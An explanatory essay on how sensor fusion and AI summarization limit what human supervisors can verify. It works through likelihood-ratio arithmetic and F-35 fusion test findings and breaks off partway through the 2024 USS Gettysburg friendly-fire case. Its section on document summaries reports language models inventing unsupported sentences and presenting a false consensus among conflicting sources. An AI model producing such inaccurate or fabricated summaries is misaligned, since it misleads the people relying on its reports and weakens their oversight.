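# How AI sensor fusion changes what a human supervisor can actually verify

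## What sensor fusion and summarization keep and discard

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors or other sources into one estimate, such as a single position and identity for an aircraft. The field developed around military surveillance in the 1980s, and robots and automated vehicles now depend on it too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do something similar when they condense many documents into a page. Often a person, such as a pilot, watch officer, intelligence analyst or caseworker, must review the result and approve or reject it.

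Organizations count on the human supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes. But a wrong estimate usually looks exactly like a right one, and several steps before the display, the machine may have discarded the evidence that would distinguish them. How much the supervisor can verify therefore depends on what the machine kept and whether anyone can recover what it discarded.

### How many readings become one symbol

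*Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) defines data fusion as "combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be nearly anything, such as a radio signal, a ship, or a relationship between two military units. The paper revisits a scheme that fusion experts and US government agencies drew up in the late 1980s to sort fusion into levels. The lowest level deals with signals, the next with individual objects, and higher levels with situations and their likely outcomes. An error about one object can spread to the higher levels because an assessment of a situation starts from the list of objects in it.

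Suppose an aircraft is approaching a coast covered by a radar, an infrared camera and a receiver for radio emissions. The radar picks up echoes from the aircraft, and also from rain, waves and birds. Detection software keeps only the echoes stronger than a set threshold. A low threshold fills the screen with clutter, but raising it also removes faint objects. An empty patch of screen can therefore mean either that the sky there is empty or that an object's echo fell just below the threshold.

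The next step is association, which matches readings to objects. *Complexity and Performance Assessment for Data Fusion Systems* (Hofmann and Jameson, Lockheed Martin, 1998) describes how software for an army helicopter did this. The system keeps a set of tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. When new reports arrive, a similarity function scores how well each report fits each track, a "gate" discards the poor fits, and an assignment algorithm picks the best overall pairing. A report that fits no track may start a new one.

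Engineers worry most about the step that matches reports to tracks. If two aircraft cross paths and the software swaps their reports, each aircraft's new reports are added to the other's history. Every new reading updates position and velocity, but a friend-or-foe label carries forward, which is why Hofmann and Jameson call such labels "especially vulnerable". Once the algorithm has chosen a pairing, it normally discards the second-best one, even if that was almost as good.

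With the readings sorted, the system estimates the object's state. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) explains that raw measurements are not enough because they contain errors and are often partial. Satellite navigation, for example, may give a vehicle's position but not its heading. An estimator therefore adds a model of how the object moves. It predicts where the object should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated uncertainty. Li gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If we assume it is an aeroplane, it is somewhere in East Asia, and if we also assume it flew west for the whole hour, it is near Wuhan. The extra precision comes from the assumption about its movement, so the estimate is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

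Some information is discarded before it reaches the fusion computer. On tactical aircraft, the software often receives finished tracks from other systems without the underlying measurements, according to *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms* (Thomas and Turpen, 2013). Information about the size of the errors is frequently missing, and the timing can be uncertain.

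Classification adds a type and an allegiance to the track, using clues such as radio emissions, speed and route. Finally, the display turns all of this into a symbol with a colour and perhaps a number. A track that is 67% likely to be hostile may get the same red mark as one that is 97% likely, depending on where the designers set the cut-off.

### Why anyone would want this

Working from raw sensor returns is usually worse than relying on the fused picture. Hofmann and Jameson's helicopter software ran ten cycles a second, and its matching step could compare every report with every track in each cycle. With 50 of each, that comes to 25,000 comparisons a second. No crew could keep up, and a crew that tried would miss aircraft that the fused picture shows plainly.

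A fused estimate can also be more accurate than the estimate from any single sensor. When two estimates have independent errors, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add. Two sensors that are each typically off by 100 metres give a combined error of about 71 metres. The gain is larger when the sensors have different weaknesses. A radar may measure distance well and direction poorly, while an infrared camera does the reverse, so the region that fits both measurements is much smaller than the region that fits either one alone.

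*Achieving "Fairness" in Data Fusion Performance Evaluation Development* (Llinas, 2006), a report to the US Air Force, lists what designers of fighter aircraft want from fusion: better detection with fewer false alarms, faster and more reliable identification, and less sensitivity to a fault in a single sensor. These are sensible design goals rather than measured results. The report's operational considerations also include the ability to display individual-sensor tracks as well as the composite, so engineers were already treating access to the separate tracks as an ordinary feature.

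### What "67% hostile" can mean

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the reading if the aircraft is hostile, divided by the probability of the same reading if it isn't. A ratio of 4 favours "hostile" by four to one, a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 favours "not hostile" by ten to one. If the sensors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

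final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose the odds that an object is hostile start out even, and three sensors report likelihood ratios of 4, 5 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Ratios of 2, 1 and 1 give the same result. The display reads "67% hostile" in both cases, and doesn't show that in the first case one sensor's evidence pointed strongly against hostile.

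Yet one aircraft has set off a sharp conflict among the sensors and the other has produced hardly any evidence at all. Removing one reading at a time makes the difference plain:

| Reading removed | Sensors giving 4, 5 and 0.1 | Sensors giving 2, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| First | 33% | 50% |
| Second | 29% | 67% |
| Third | 95% | 67% |

In the conflicting case, the correct figure depends on whether the third reading is sound. If that reading came from another aircraft and the association step attached it to the wrong track, the true figure is 95%. If instead the first two sensors share a fault and the third is right, the figure is 9%, based on the third reading alone. A supervisor who could see the three ratios would know to check for these errors. In the weak agreement case, there is little to investigate, and it makes sense to gather more data if time allows.

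Multiplying the ratios also gives the wrong answer when the readings aren't independent. Suppose a patrol aircraft sends one report with a ratio of 4, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. The report reaches a command centre directly, and then again through a ship that has included it in its own track. If the centre's software treats these as two reports, it computes 4 × 4 = 16, and the display goes up to 94% even though there is no new evidence.

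The same thing happens with positions. Li shows that fusing an estimate with itself halves its stated variance but leaves the real error unchanged. If two systems keep passing the estimate back and forth, the variance shrinks to a half, a third, a fifth, an eighth and a thirteenth of the original, and on toward zero, although the estimate still rests on one observation. Li compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true".

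If the software has a record of what the two reports share, it can correct for the double counting by dividing out the overlap: 16 / 4 = 4. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that doing this exactly requires tracking the "pedigree" of every piece of information through the network. Without such a record, engineers can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which gives the two inputs weights that sum to one. Applied to the ratios, the same idea gives 4^w × 4^(1−w) = 4 for any weight w, so a repeated report adds nothing. But two independent reports would also give 4 when they should give 16, which is why Li calls the method's estimates pessimistic.

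### What a perfect summary still loses

There is a general limit behind these examples, known as the data processing inequality. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course on information theory, puts it in words: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." Let X be the truth about the aircraft, Y the full set of readings, and Z a result that the software computes from Y alone. Then

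X → Y → Z implies I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The shortfall is exactly I(X;Y|Z), the information about the truth that the readings still hold for someone who has already seen the result.

A fused result can't hold more information than Y, which stands for all the readings together, but it may hold far more than any single reading.

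Sometimes a summary keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest, and it is then called a *sufficient statistic*. Xie's example is a bent coin. The number of heads in a series of independent tosses is enough to estimate the chance of heads. Given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally probable however bent the coin is, so the order adds no information about the chance of heads.

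The fused odds on the aircraft are also a sufficient statistic. If the ratios are correct and the sensors are independent, then 4, 5 and 0.1 justify the same belief as 2, 1 and 1, and a commander who acts on "67%" loses nothing by not seeing the separate ratios. This is a strong defence of the simple display, but it depends on both conditions being true.

Suppose twenty coin tosses come out as ten heads followed by ten tails. The count, ten heads out of twenty, is consistent with a fair coin. But there are 184,756 ways to arrange ten heads among twenty tosses, and only two of them consist of one unbroken run of each. If the tosses were independent with a constant chance of heads, the odds against such a pattern, given ten heads, would be more than 90,000 to 1. Someone probably switched the coin halfway, but the count can't show this because it doesn't record the order of the tosses.

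*Induced replication and the assessment of models* (Battey and Reid, 2026) sets out the general logic of checking a model, which goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1937. Given only the sufficient statistic, the model predicts what the complete data should look like. If the actual data look extreme compared with that prediction, the model is in doubt. In ordinary linear regression with n observations, d coefficients and one variance to estimate, exactly d + 1 degrees of freedom go into the estimates and the other n − (d + 1) are available for checking the model.

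A person checking a model needs more than its estimate. In a textbook passage quoted in Mayo (2014), *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, George Casella and Roger Berger write that most model checking necessarily uses something other than a sufficient statistic, such as the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the fitted model. They think this violates the principle that inference should rest on sufficient statistics. Mayo replies that the principle assumes a valid model, so it doesn't apply while the model is in question.

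In the aircraft example, a sensor whose ratios are correct will give 0.1 or lower at most one time in ten when the aircraft is hostile. When the aircraft is not hostile, one sensor giving 4 or more and another giving 5 or more should happen together at most one time in twenty. The readings 4, 5 and 0.1 therefore include something fairly unusual whether or not the aircraft is hostile. Unlike the readings 2, 1 and 1, they give a reason to look for a fault, but they don't prove there is one, because such coincidences will happen over a long day with many contacts.

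To some extent, the display could show a warning instead of the raw readings. Battey and Reid note that a statistic with more dimensions than the quantity it estimates can contain a part that is useful for testing the model. A "sensors disagree" light would work in a similar way, catching the kinds of misfit its designers anticipated. Battey and Reid also caution that Bartlett's approach may have little sensitivity to departures from the model, so even complete data may not reveal a bad model.

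The errors can rarely be measured directly in the field. Most of Hofmann and Jameson's performance measures require the true positions and identities, which are known only in simulations and on instrumented test ranges. Their approach also assumes that nobody is feeding the sensors misleading reports, though an enemy would have good reason to do so.

### Summaries of documents

Much like a fusion system, a language model that summarizes twenty reports has to select the passages that matter, match those about the same event, and work out what they mean together. It normally does this while writing, so it produces no separate list of matched passages for anyone to inspect.

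Conflict between sources can disappear in a summary just as it does in "67% hostile". *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied film reviews, in which critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. It describes summaries that average the disagreement away and "project a consensus that does not exist". The model has all the reviews, so the problem is how it combines them. Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well, but several others did much worse with the same methods. The paper's remedy is to compute a combined verdict on each aspect before the model puts the verdicts into prose.

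Omissions are harder to spot. Every sentence in a summary can be true even if the summary leaves out the one qualification that mattered. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that the missing fact leaves nothing in the output to inspect. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) cites evaluations in which omissions were the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records.

Karkehabadi and colleagues look for omissions by changing one fact in the source, say from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and hardly change if it doesn't. Using several replacements for each fact, the method ranked an incomplete summary as more suspect than a complete one in 76% to 83% of comparisons, compared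 with 64% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. But a version with a single replacement dropped to around 60% after the researchers corrected for the effect of rewording alone. The method also only works for someone who has the source and already knows which fact to check.

Summarization differs from sensor fusion in one respect, because a language model can also add a sentence that no source supports. A false track on a radar screen at least began with some reading, perhaps from a flock of birds. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters scored the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. People also add outside material to summaries, but more often as deliberate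 context, whereas the models more often made it up. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

A summary can include information that isn't in the source documents because the model also draws on what it absorbed in training. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the documents aren't the model's only input. Some of the added information may be correct, but the reader can't tell from the summary alone which sentences came from the documents.

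Omissions are also harder to check for than additions. A checker can search the documents for support for a suspicious sentence, but finding an omission requires reading everything or getting help. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats fabrication as inherent to the technology and focuses on helping a human reviewer by pointing out unsupported claims and missing facts.

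### Verification and four levels of access

From here on, verification means checking a result against evidence that could show it to be wrong. Rereading the summary doesn't count, and neither does looking at the same track on a second screen that draws on the same computer. A supervisor who sees only the result can still use general knowledge to reject an absurd one, but will miss plausible errors.

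Two other terms describe ways in which verification fails. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The evidence may be one click away, but the supervisor doesn't open it. Later experiments measure this behaviour. A *common-cause error* is a single fault that misleads both the machine and the person checking it. If a navigation fault shifts every position by two kilometres, an officer who compares the track with a map from the same navigation system will find that they agree, however careful the officer is.

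What a supervisor can verify depends on the kind of access they have, and four levels cover most cases.

| Level of access | What the supervisor has | For the "67% hostile" aircraft | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | The machine's conclusion, perhaps with a probability | "67% hostile" | Conflict, double counting, old data |
| Result with provenance | The conclusion, plus a record of which sources fed it, how old they are and what processing they went through | Three sensors contributed, one of them forty seconds ago | Whether the sources actually support the conclusion |
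| Raw evidence on request | The means to open the readings, images, recordings or documents themselves | The signals behind the ratios 4, 5 and 0.1 | Faulty sensors, misfiled evidence, anything the system never collected |
| Independent channel | A way to reach evidence that does not pass through the system under check | A radio call to the pilot, or a lookout with binoculars | Faults that the channel and the system have in common |

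Provenance is enough to expose the double-counted report, because both copies trace back to one patrol aircraft. It doesn't show that one sensor's reading conflicts with the other two. To see that, the supervisor has to open the evidence, and even the evidence can mislead if the machine sorted it wrongly. For example, the association step may have filed a genuine photograph of the wrong aircraft under this track.

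An independent channel avoids that problem, but it may be only partly independent. A second radar of the same make may share the first one's blind spots, and two databases may have copied the same bad entry. The channel can also be much cruder than the system it checks; a lookout can't measure speed the way a radar can. The levels aren't strictly cumulative either, since someone may be able to telephone the lookout but have no access to the sensor data.

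Supervisors need time to check the raw recording as much as they need permission to open it. If the recording takes ten minutes to load and the decision is due in one, the supervisor sees only the result, even if the recording is available according to the manual.

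## The F-35 cockpit, where many sensors become one track

The F-35 is a single-seat fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Its software combines readings from five sensor systems and two data links and shows the pilot a map with one symbol for each object. Crews of older fighters did much of this work themselves.

Most of what the public knows about this software comes from Lockheed Martin's engineers, who present it favorably. The main independent source is the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose yearly reports are much blunter but leave out classified details.

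### Separate, correlated and fused displays

Skaff (2013), Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface, distinguishes three cockpit designs. In the oldest, each sensor has its own display and controls, and the crew combine the readings in their heads. In the F-15E Strike Eagle, this job falls to a second crew member, the weapon systems officer. One of these officers told Skaff that the routine was to scan three displays (radar, electronic warfare and data link), build a mental picture, pass it to the pilot, and compare notes with the officers in the other three aircraft of the formation. Skaff reports that experienced officers did this extremely well but needed hundreds of hours of practice.

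Correlated displays put all the readings on one screen, so the crew no longer have to look back and forth. But each sensor still draws its own tracks, so a single aircraft can appear several times. Skaff once flew an F-16 against fighters whose new data link drew every track, friendly or hostile, on top of the radar picture. Their pilots had more information than anyone else in the fight, but they lost because they stared at the screen and forgot what was happening outside the canopy.

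The F-35's fusion engine is software that merges the sensors' tracks and shows a red diamond for a foe, a green circle for a friend and a yellow square for a suspect. It also directs the sensors and shares data with other F-35s.

The clutter on a correlated display was a nuisance, but it was also informative, because two symbols side by side could mean that the radar and the data link gave different positions for one aircraft or different counts of aircraft. A fusion engine resolves these differences and displays only the result.

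Something similar happens between aircraft. The four Strike Eagle officers each built a separate picture and then compared them, so one officer's mistake had a fair chance of conflicting with what the others saw. In a formation of F-35s, Skaff writes, a brand-new pilot sees the same picture as a leader with 1,000 hours in the jet. This helps the new pilot a great deal, but if four pilots agree because their software draws on shared data, their agreement is weaker evidence that the picture is right.

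### How five sensor systems produce a track

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes the aircraft's sensors and the software that combines their data. Each sensor lacks something that another can supply.

| Sensor system | What it contributes | What it can't supply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction and speed | Anything outside its field of view |
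| Electronic warfare receivers | Direction and likely type of a radio emitter | Anything about an aircraft that stays silent |
| Six infrared cameras around the airframe | Direction of heat sources on every side | Distance, or friend from foe |
| Targeting camera | A magnified infrared image and a laser range | A wide view |
| Communication and identification radios | Replies from friendly aircraft, data from other units | Proof that an aircraft that doesn't reply is hostile |

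The software puts new readings through the usual association and estimation. For each track, it keeps a position, a velocity and their *covariance*, which describes the likely size of the errors and how they relate to one another. It also keeps an affiliation, a class and a type, with a confidence attached. A rule the pilot can program sets how much evidence the system needs before it declares an identity.

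About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and checks each one against a required standard of accuracy and completeness. Any shortfall becomes an "information need", and a scheduler picks a sensor and a mode to fill it, while saving some sensor time to search for new objects. In Skaff's example, an infrared sensor has found an object's direction but not its distance, so the software points the radar along the same line to measure it. The pilot doesn't have to do anything. Pilots can still ask for particular information or targets, according to Aviation Today's report on a 2018 conference talk by Lockheed Martin's Thomas Frey.

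The software therefore selects which evidence to collect as well as how to combine it. This saves a lot of work, but it could also make some errors last longer. A track with a wrong identity but high confidence may meet the required standard, so the scheduler may turn the sensors elsewhere when another look would have exposed the mistake.

Judging by the public accounts, all of this is conventional estimation. Lemons and colleagues describe statistical estimates, identification rules and a scheduler, and they mention no machine learning. To recognize a radar signal, the aircraft compares it with a library of known emitters that specialists prepare in advance from intelligence. DOT&E's fiscal year 2017 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, describes how a US laboratory builds and tests a separate data load for each major region. The laboratory expected to take 12 to 15 months to deliver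 the first verified load for the software version then in development, and it didn't have enough signal generators to imitate a dense modern air defence. Lockheed Martin hasn't published the algorithms, so they may contain some learned component. Even without one, a wrong library entry or a badly matched pair of readings can cause an error in the F-35's picture.

### What the aircraft share

F-35s exchange data over the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), which Lockheed Martin designed around a formation of four. According to Lemons and colleagues, the link carries each track's state, covariance and identification features, along with passive radio data (what the receivers have picked up from other emitters). The covariance lets the receiving aircraft judge how much weight to give a track. Two aircraft in different places can use the passive data to locate an emitter by crossing their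 lines of direction, which neither could do immediately on its own.

Frey's talk explained how the designers try to prevent double counting. The complete picture in each cockpit, which Frey calls Tier 3, includes data from other aircraft, or "rumors". Each jet transmits only Tier 1 data, which is what its own sensors have measured. But this rule covers only what an F-35 sends. Tracks from other aircraft and ships over the older Link 16 network may already have been fused elsewhere.

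First-hand data can also be wrong. If one jet's sensors and software produce two tracks for a single aircraft, both tracks count as first-hand, so the rule allows both.

### Why false and duplicate tracks were so hard to remove

Frey described an F-35 with 35 other aircraft nearby. The infrared cameras might detect all 35, the electronic warfare receivers 22, and the radar the six in its field of view. That makes 63 detections, which the software has to sort into 35 tracks. If four F-35s had the same view, there would be 252 detections. At least seven of the 35 would show up only in infrared, so the jet's own sensors would give just their direction.

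Lemons and colleagues call the amount and detail of the data arriving over MADL one of the largest challenges in the fusion design. The software had to make sure the displayed tracks were real and not duplicated. The last few software builds of the development programme concentrated on this problem.

A small misalignment between sensors can make one aircraft appear as two. Suppose the radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, and the infrared cameras place it half a degree to one side. At that distance, half a degree is about 520 metres. If the software only matches detections within 100 metres of each other, it will start a second track. Engineers can raise that limit, but then the software may merge two real aircraft flying 400 metres apart into one track, so a setting that works well for a lone bomber may be wrong for a tight formation of fighters.

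A passive radio receiver measures only the direction of a signal. If two F-35s detect the same three ground radars, their lines of direction can cross at nine points, only three of which mark a radar. The software needs more information, such as the characteristics of each signal, to identify those three.

### What the testers found

DOT&E reported fusion errors for years. In his 2014 annual report, J. Michael Gilmore, then its director, called the fusion of both onboard and outside data "still deficient" (quoted in Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems*). The infrared cameras also kept producing false tracks. Gilmore (2016) told the Senate in April 2016 that the programme had ended flight tests of the Block 3i software in October 2015 and released it to military units despite its fusion problems.

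DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2016 is the most detailed public account, and in it DOT&E called fusion performance "still unacceptable". When all the sensors contributed, air tracks often split, or several false tracks appeared on a single target. In early tests, the workaround was to switch some sensors off. The extra readings made the picture worse because the software failed to match them, even though in theory another sensor can only add information.

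Ground threats caused similar trouble. A single emitter often produced several false tracks. When a track timed out and dropped off the display, the pilot couldn't recall it. This is a serious limitation with air-defence radars that switch on only briefly. DOT&E also found that the problems multiplied when aircraft in a formation shared bad tracks over MADL.

The 2017 report covers fusion in less detail. Faults in fusion and in the software that controls weapons delayed weapons tests, because engineers had to find and fix them before the next test. The programme still had about 1,000 open deficiencies. DOT&E's 2020 report found that the total had changed little since development ended, because new deficiencies were found about as fast as old ones were fixed. These totals include everything from software to landing gear, so they can't show whether fusion improved.

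The results of the formal combat trials, which should have settled the question, are mostly secret. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report on the trials that DOT&E completed in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) summarized the public findings, mainly poor reliability, inaccurate guns and doubts about cyber defence. In DOT&E's accompanying assessment of later software (2024), most of the findings on combat effectiveness are blank.

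DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, doesn't mention fusion errors. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the newest software for the older computers, many of them about functions that had worked in previous versions, so a fusion fault that engineers fixed in 2018 could have returned. According to the report, pilots sometimes have to restart the mission systems in flight. The maintenance system doesn't log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. Since restarts often go unrecorded, a false track that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in the statistics.

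### What a pilot can still check

SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), an article on a defence website that draws on Skaff, describes a control that lets an F-35 pilot select one sensor and see only its track instead of the fused picture. Engineers added it because test pilots would otherwise have had trouble testing any sensor separately. The article doesn't make clear whether squadron pilots have it in combat. A list of the sensors behind each track would also help pilots check the fused picture, but neither Skaff nor Lemons and colleagues describe one.

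Pilots can also look at camera images. The helmet shows the infrared view in any direction, even straight down through the floor, and the targeting camera gives a magnified image of wherever the pilot or the fusion software points it. These images are much closer to raw evidence than a red diamond is, but they aren't fully independent of the fusion engine, because the cameras also feed it. If the software points the targeting camera and the image is empty, the track may be false, or its position may only be slightly off.

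Image quality limits this check. According to DOT&E's 2016 report, many pilots considered the targeting camera worse than those on older aircraft for making out and identifying targets at useful distances. Humid air often forced them to fly closer than they wanted. In the bombing tests that the 2017 report covers, the camera's tracker occasionally jumped from a moving target to a warm patch of background.

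The pilot's last resorts are their own eyes and the radio. The National Interest's *F-35* (2018), a critical opinion piece, says that pilots had to sort real targets from false ones, usually by asking other pilots, even though fusion was meant to take over that sorting. DOT&E's 2016 report partly supports this account. It describes pilots confirming targeting messages by voice because the data links sometimes dropped or hid information.

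The table lists the errors each check could plausibly catch. These are inferences from how the equipment works, because DOT&E's public reports don't include tests of whether pilots catch such errors.

| Check | Errors it could reveal | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's tracks alone | A duplicate that arises only when the software combines sensors | A wrong entry in the emitter library |
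| Infrared image | A symbol with nothing behind it, or two symbols for one aircraft | Wrong allegiance, if both sides fly similar aircraft |
| View outside | The same errors, and a nearby aircraft missing from the display | Nearly everything at long range |
| Radio call to another pilot | A false track that only one jet's sensors produced | An error that both jets share |

Pilots don't have time for many of these checks. If two fighters fly head-on at 500 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by about 510 metres a second. Starting 50 kilometres apart, they meet in a little over a minute and a half. If a pilot can recognize the other aircraft by eye at five kilometres, fewer than ten seconds remain, and the pilot may have decided to fire a missile long before then. The infrared image shows targets from farther away, and a pilot circling above a ground target may have several minutes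 to study it. In a fast air battle with a dozen tracks, the pilot can probably check one or two and has to trust the rest.

A wrong identification is among the most dangerous errors, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft in 2024, and it is especially hard to catch. Suppose one F-35 picks up a radio signal from another aircraft, matches it to the wrong library entry and passes the identification features to a second F-35, whose software marks the aircraft as hostile. The second pilot checks the radar track alone and finds it solid and in the right place. The infrared image shows a hot spot that could be any fighter. The first pilot confirms over the radio that the aircraft is hostile, because that display also shows the red diamond that marks a hostile. All three checks seem to support the label, but none of them tests whether the library match was correct.

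Checking the signal with the second jet's receivers may not help either. The laboratory prepares one data load per region, so both jets probably carry the same library and would make the same mistake, which is known as a common-cause error. A ground controller with a flight plan, or a pilot close enough to see the markings, would be better able to catch it than a wingman in an identical aircraft.

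In 2016, test squadrons carried out 18 trials with satellite-guided bombs, which steer to a set of coordinates. The cockpit displays of the time didn't let pilots confirm the coordinates that the aircraft had passed to the bomb, and DOT&E found that this contributed to the release of two weapons on the wrong targets. This wasn't strictly a fusion error, but the pilots were in much the same position because they couldn't see which target the system had selected.

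Newer software fixed only part of the problem. It showed the coordinates the aircraft had sent, but not those the bomb had loaded. If the transfer went wrong, the display would show the right coordinates while the bomb steered by different ones. Rules of engagement sometimes require the pilot to read the coordinates back to a controller on the ground before releasing a weapon. When DOT&E wrote its report, the military services were still determining whether the new display met that requirement.

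### Attention gained, readings lost

Skaff argues for fusion by calling displays "focus magnets". A pilot who has to adjust radar settings and compare three screens has less attention left for tactics or the view outside. The pilots Lockheed Martin quotes agree. In its *Outsight In*, Air Force pilot Christopher Jeffers says the jet "knows what you want and increases battlespace awareness". Lemons and colleagues also cite a 2017 exercise in which F-35s achieved a simulated kill ratio of 20 to 1.

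This evidence is encouraging but thin. A manufacturer picks which pilots to quote, and the kill ratio reflects stealth, training and tactics as well as fusion. By contrast, the pilots DOT&E heard from in 2016 said that shortcomings in the fused map reduced their awareness and added to their workload, because working around its faults took time. Both accounts may be accurate, since the 2016 complaints concern early software and later builds targeted this kind of clutter.

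Neither account measures whether pilots notice when the picture is wrong. A pilot can feel fully aware of a situation that the display misrepresents, and a clean display probably makes that feeling stronger. The Strike Eagle's separate displays kept the evidence in view, but a tired or inexperienced crew might fail to put it together.

Fusion is still probably the better default for someone flying alone. Few pilots could use 63 separate detections, and going back to three screens would bring back the errors that Skaff describes. But a fused map doesn't have to hide the readings it combines. The F-35's engineers built a single-sensor view for their test pilots. Offering that view in combat, perhaps only for the track the pilot is about to fire on, seems to require interface design and training more than new technology.

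## USS Gettysburg fires on its own side's aircraft, 2024

On a December night in 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American fighters over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other just missed a second Super Hornet. Unlike an F-35 pilot, who has to check the fused picture alone and often in seconds, the cruiser had a room full of people watching its picture and an aircraft carrier nearby with its own displays.

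The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists human causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a crew that didn't challenge a bad decision. The investigators also found faults in most of the equipment that could have shown the jets were friendly.

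### From the strike to the second missile

The Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on the evening of 21 December. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

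*Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Dhruv Shukla, draws a chronology from the Navy's report. By 21:51 Greenwich time, the strike aircraft were back on the carrier, but some defensive patrols, a radar plane and several tankers were still flying. The two Super Hornets had been refuelling other jets and were among the last to return. People on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

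At 23:23 the cruiser detected two incoming tracks. The captain, the tactical action officer and the anti-aircraft warfare officer handled them. About a minute later, the ship announced over the radio that it was engaging the first track, and fired. About 40 seconds later, it did the same for the second.

The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, about a minute's flight. Its crew saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

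### How a warship tells friend from foe

Radar shows where an aircraft is and how fast it is moving, but not whose side it is on. The Gettysburg's combat system, Aegis, relies mostly on friendly aircraft to identify themselves. With Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the ship transmits a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft sends a coded reply. Mode 5 is the encrypted military version of IFF. Link 16 is a radio data network on which each aircraft and ship broadcasts its own position and identity. A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), lets ships and aircraft pool their radar data.

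The table draws on TWZ, Air Force Times and Shukla for the condition of each source.

| Source | What it adds | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track, so that an identity stays attached to the right aircraft | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, so that a helicopter could land |
| IFF | A coded reply from a friend | Five failures and resets in the last five hours |
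| Link 16 | A friend's own report of its position and identity | Down from about 18:15 to just after 21:00, with a fault in the position reports |
| CEC | Other units' radar data | Known faults since the start of the deployment |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view of the same airspace from above | Radar problems |

IFF was the worst of these. In the week before the incident, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. Sometimes old replies stayed on the screen, and sometimes the system failed at the association step, where it should have correlated IFF replies with CEC data. An aircraft can reply correctly and the ship can receive the reply, but the operator still sees an unknown contact if the software doesn't attach the reply to the right track.

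The radar gap could have had a similar effect. When the system loses track of an aircraft, the software may pick it up again as a new object with no history. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, believes this happened. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written in early 2025 from unnamed sources, Eyer says that an operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that an operator labelled the jet a missile when the radar found it again afterwards. Press accounts of the Navy's report confirm the reduced radar coverage but not the earlier IFF reply.

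### What the silence was worth

New operators had come on shift in the combat information center, the room where a warship's crew directs combat, while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they didn't know IFF was malfunctioning and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

A missing IFF reply is suspicious only if the ship would normally have received one from a friendly aircraft. Suppose a working IFF system gets replies from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and a missile never replies. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft (1 ÷ 0.02). If faults cut the replies to 50 in 100, silence is only twice as likely from a missile (1 ÷ 0.5).

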